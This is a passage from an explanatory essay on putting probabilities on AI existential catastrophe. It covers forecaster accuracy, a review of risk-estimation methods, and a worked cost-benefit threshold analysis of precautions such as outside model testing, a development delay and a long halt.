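| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

A false-alarm rate of 50% means that half the harmless cases set off an alarm. When real threats are rare, this produces many more false alarms for each real threat caught. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 possible threats are real, and a government wants to catch 84 of those 100. Even if the rates in the table still held, it would get 4,950 false alarms from superforecasters and about 6,600 from ordinary forecasters. Roughly one alarm in 60 would be real with superforecasters, and one in 80 with ordinary forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues accept that the benefit of better forecasters may shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and nobody yet knows how rare events must be for that to happen.

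Officials can't avoid judging probabilities, but it doesn't follow that a published figure improves their judgement. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if his advisers had raised the chance of a pandemic the following year from 1% to 10%. They also ask whether he would have been more likely to act if he had known how accurate the advisers' past forecasts were. Nobody who warns of an AI catastrophe can show such a track record.

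The better argument for writing the numbers down is that others can then dispute them one at a time. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives an example from California, where oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and public agencies had argued for decades about what to do with old offshore oil platforms. Once they had a model to discuss, they turned to specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan that became law. They had an easier task than anyone assessing AI risk, because engineers and biologists can measure much of what happens to a platform. The sceptical and concerned forecasters in Rosenberg and colleagues' project also spent eight weeks discussing specific assumptions, but they hardly changed their estimates.

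### Which methods are worth the effort

Beard and colleagues compared ten ways of putting a probability on an existential hazard. They rated each on its rigour, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it, and how useful its results are. These are half of their ratings.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
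| Survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured group methods such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian network | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting a large scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

No method in the review did well on every criterion, and the ratings are informal judgements, not tests of accuracy. Every source on AI relied at least partly on personal opinion, and the review recommended more structured group methods for the subject. Researchers have since followed that advice in the 2022 tournament and in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study. Both produced better-documented estimates, but sharp disagreements remained.

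In his reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute noted that the methods with the best results were the hardest to use. He also questioned whether people always need a number. An action that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and decision-makers often ignore the final figure and learn more from the analysis behind it.

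Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that better methods tend to be harder to use, but thought researchers could easily make their methods both better and easier to use. Their original review mentions one improvement, a few hours of training that teaches most people to judge how uncertain they are.

*The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2019) gives examples of decisions that require quantifying a risk and decisions that don't. People don't need to quantify the risk from climate change before turning off the light in an empty room. But the decision whether to restrict the development of advanced AI depends on how large the risk is, because restricting it might prevent a catastrophe but would also deprive people of the technology's benefits, possibly including protection from other catastrophes.

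### When the disagreement changes the decision

The size of the risk matters when it determines whether a precaution is worth its cost. In the simplest case, a precaution is worthwhile if:

p × r × L > C

A precaution is justified if p is at least C/(r × L), where p is the probability of the catastrophe without the precaution, r is the share of that risk the precaution removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the precaution.

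Suppose, with invented figures, that the catastrophe would cost $8,000 trillion, or $1 million for each of 8 billion people, and that three precautions would each remove a tenth of the risk. Each precaution would then be worth $0.8 trillion if the risk is 0.1%, $8 trillion if it is 1%, and $160 trillion if it is 20%.

| Precaution | Cost | Lowest risk that justifies it | Worthwhile at 0.1%? | At 1%? | At 20%? |
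|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of new models | $0.1 trillion | 0.0125% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A short delay in development | $4 trillion | 0.5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| A long halt | $50 trillion | 6.25% | No | No | Yes |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% can both support outside testing without agreeing on how to weigh the considerations. On these figures, Ana and Ben would also both support the short delay, since his 0.6% is just above the threshold. They disagree only about the long halt. Ana's range matters there too, because the 6.25% threshold lies between her 4% and her 38%, so her decision depends on which figure in the range she uses. Her whole range is above the thresholds for the other two precautions, so she could leave out her single figure without affecting those decisions.

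The same figures show how much it would be worth to settle a dispute about the risk. If a government thinks that a camp estimating 0.1% and a camp estimating 20% are equally likely to be right, and it has to act today, it should use the average of about 10%, even though the average hides the disagreement. At 10%, the long halt is worth about $80 trillion, or $30 trillion more than it costs. If research could show which camp was right before the government decided, it would halt development only if the risk was 20%. It would then gain $110 trillion half of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $55 trillion. That is about $25 trillion more than it would gain by acting today, so the research would be worth up to that much, as long as waiting for it did no harm. The research would be worth nothing for the decision about outside testing, because the government would require the tests whichever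 camp was right.

These results depend heavily on the size of the loss. Some people count everyone who might ever be born, which could easily make the loss a thousand times larger. The long halt would then be justified at a risk as low as 0.00625%, and Ana and Ben's disagreement would no longer affect any of the three decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists justifies belief because the reward is infinite. People who reject such a conclusion usually object to the value placed on future lives, so a better estimate of the probability would not resolve their objection.

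The share of the risk that a precaution removes can matter just as much. A long halt might give researchers time to learn how to control AI, or it might let less careful developers take the lead. If it increased the risk of catastrophe, no probability of catastrophe would justify it as a way to reduce that risk. Ana and Ben could therefore agree on 20% and still disagree about the halt, because they expect it to affect the risk differently. Before anyone used Ana's report to decide on a halt, she would need to add estimates of the risk if governments impose one and if they do not.
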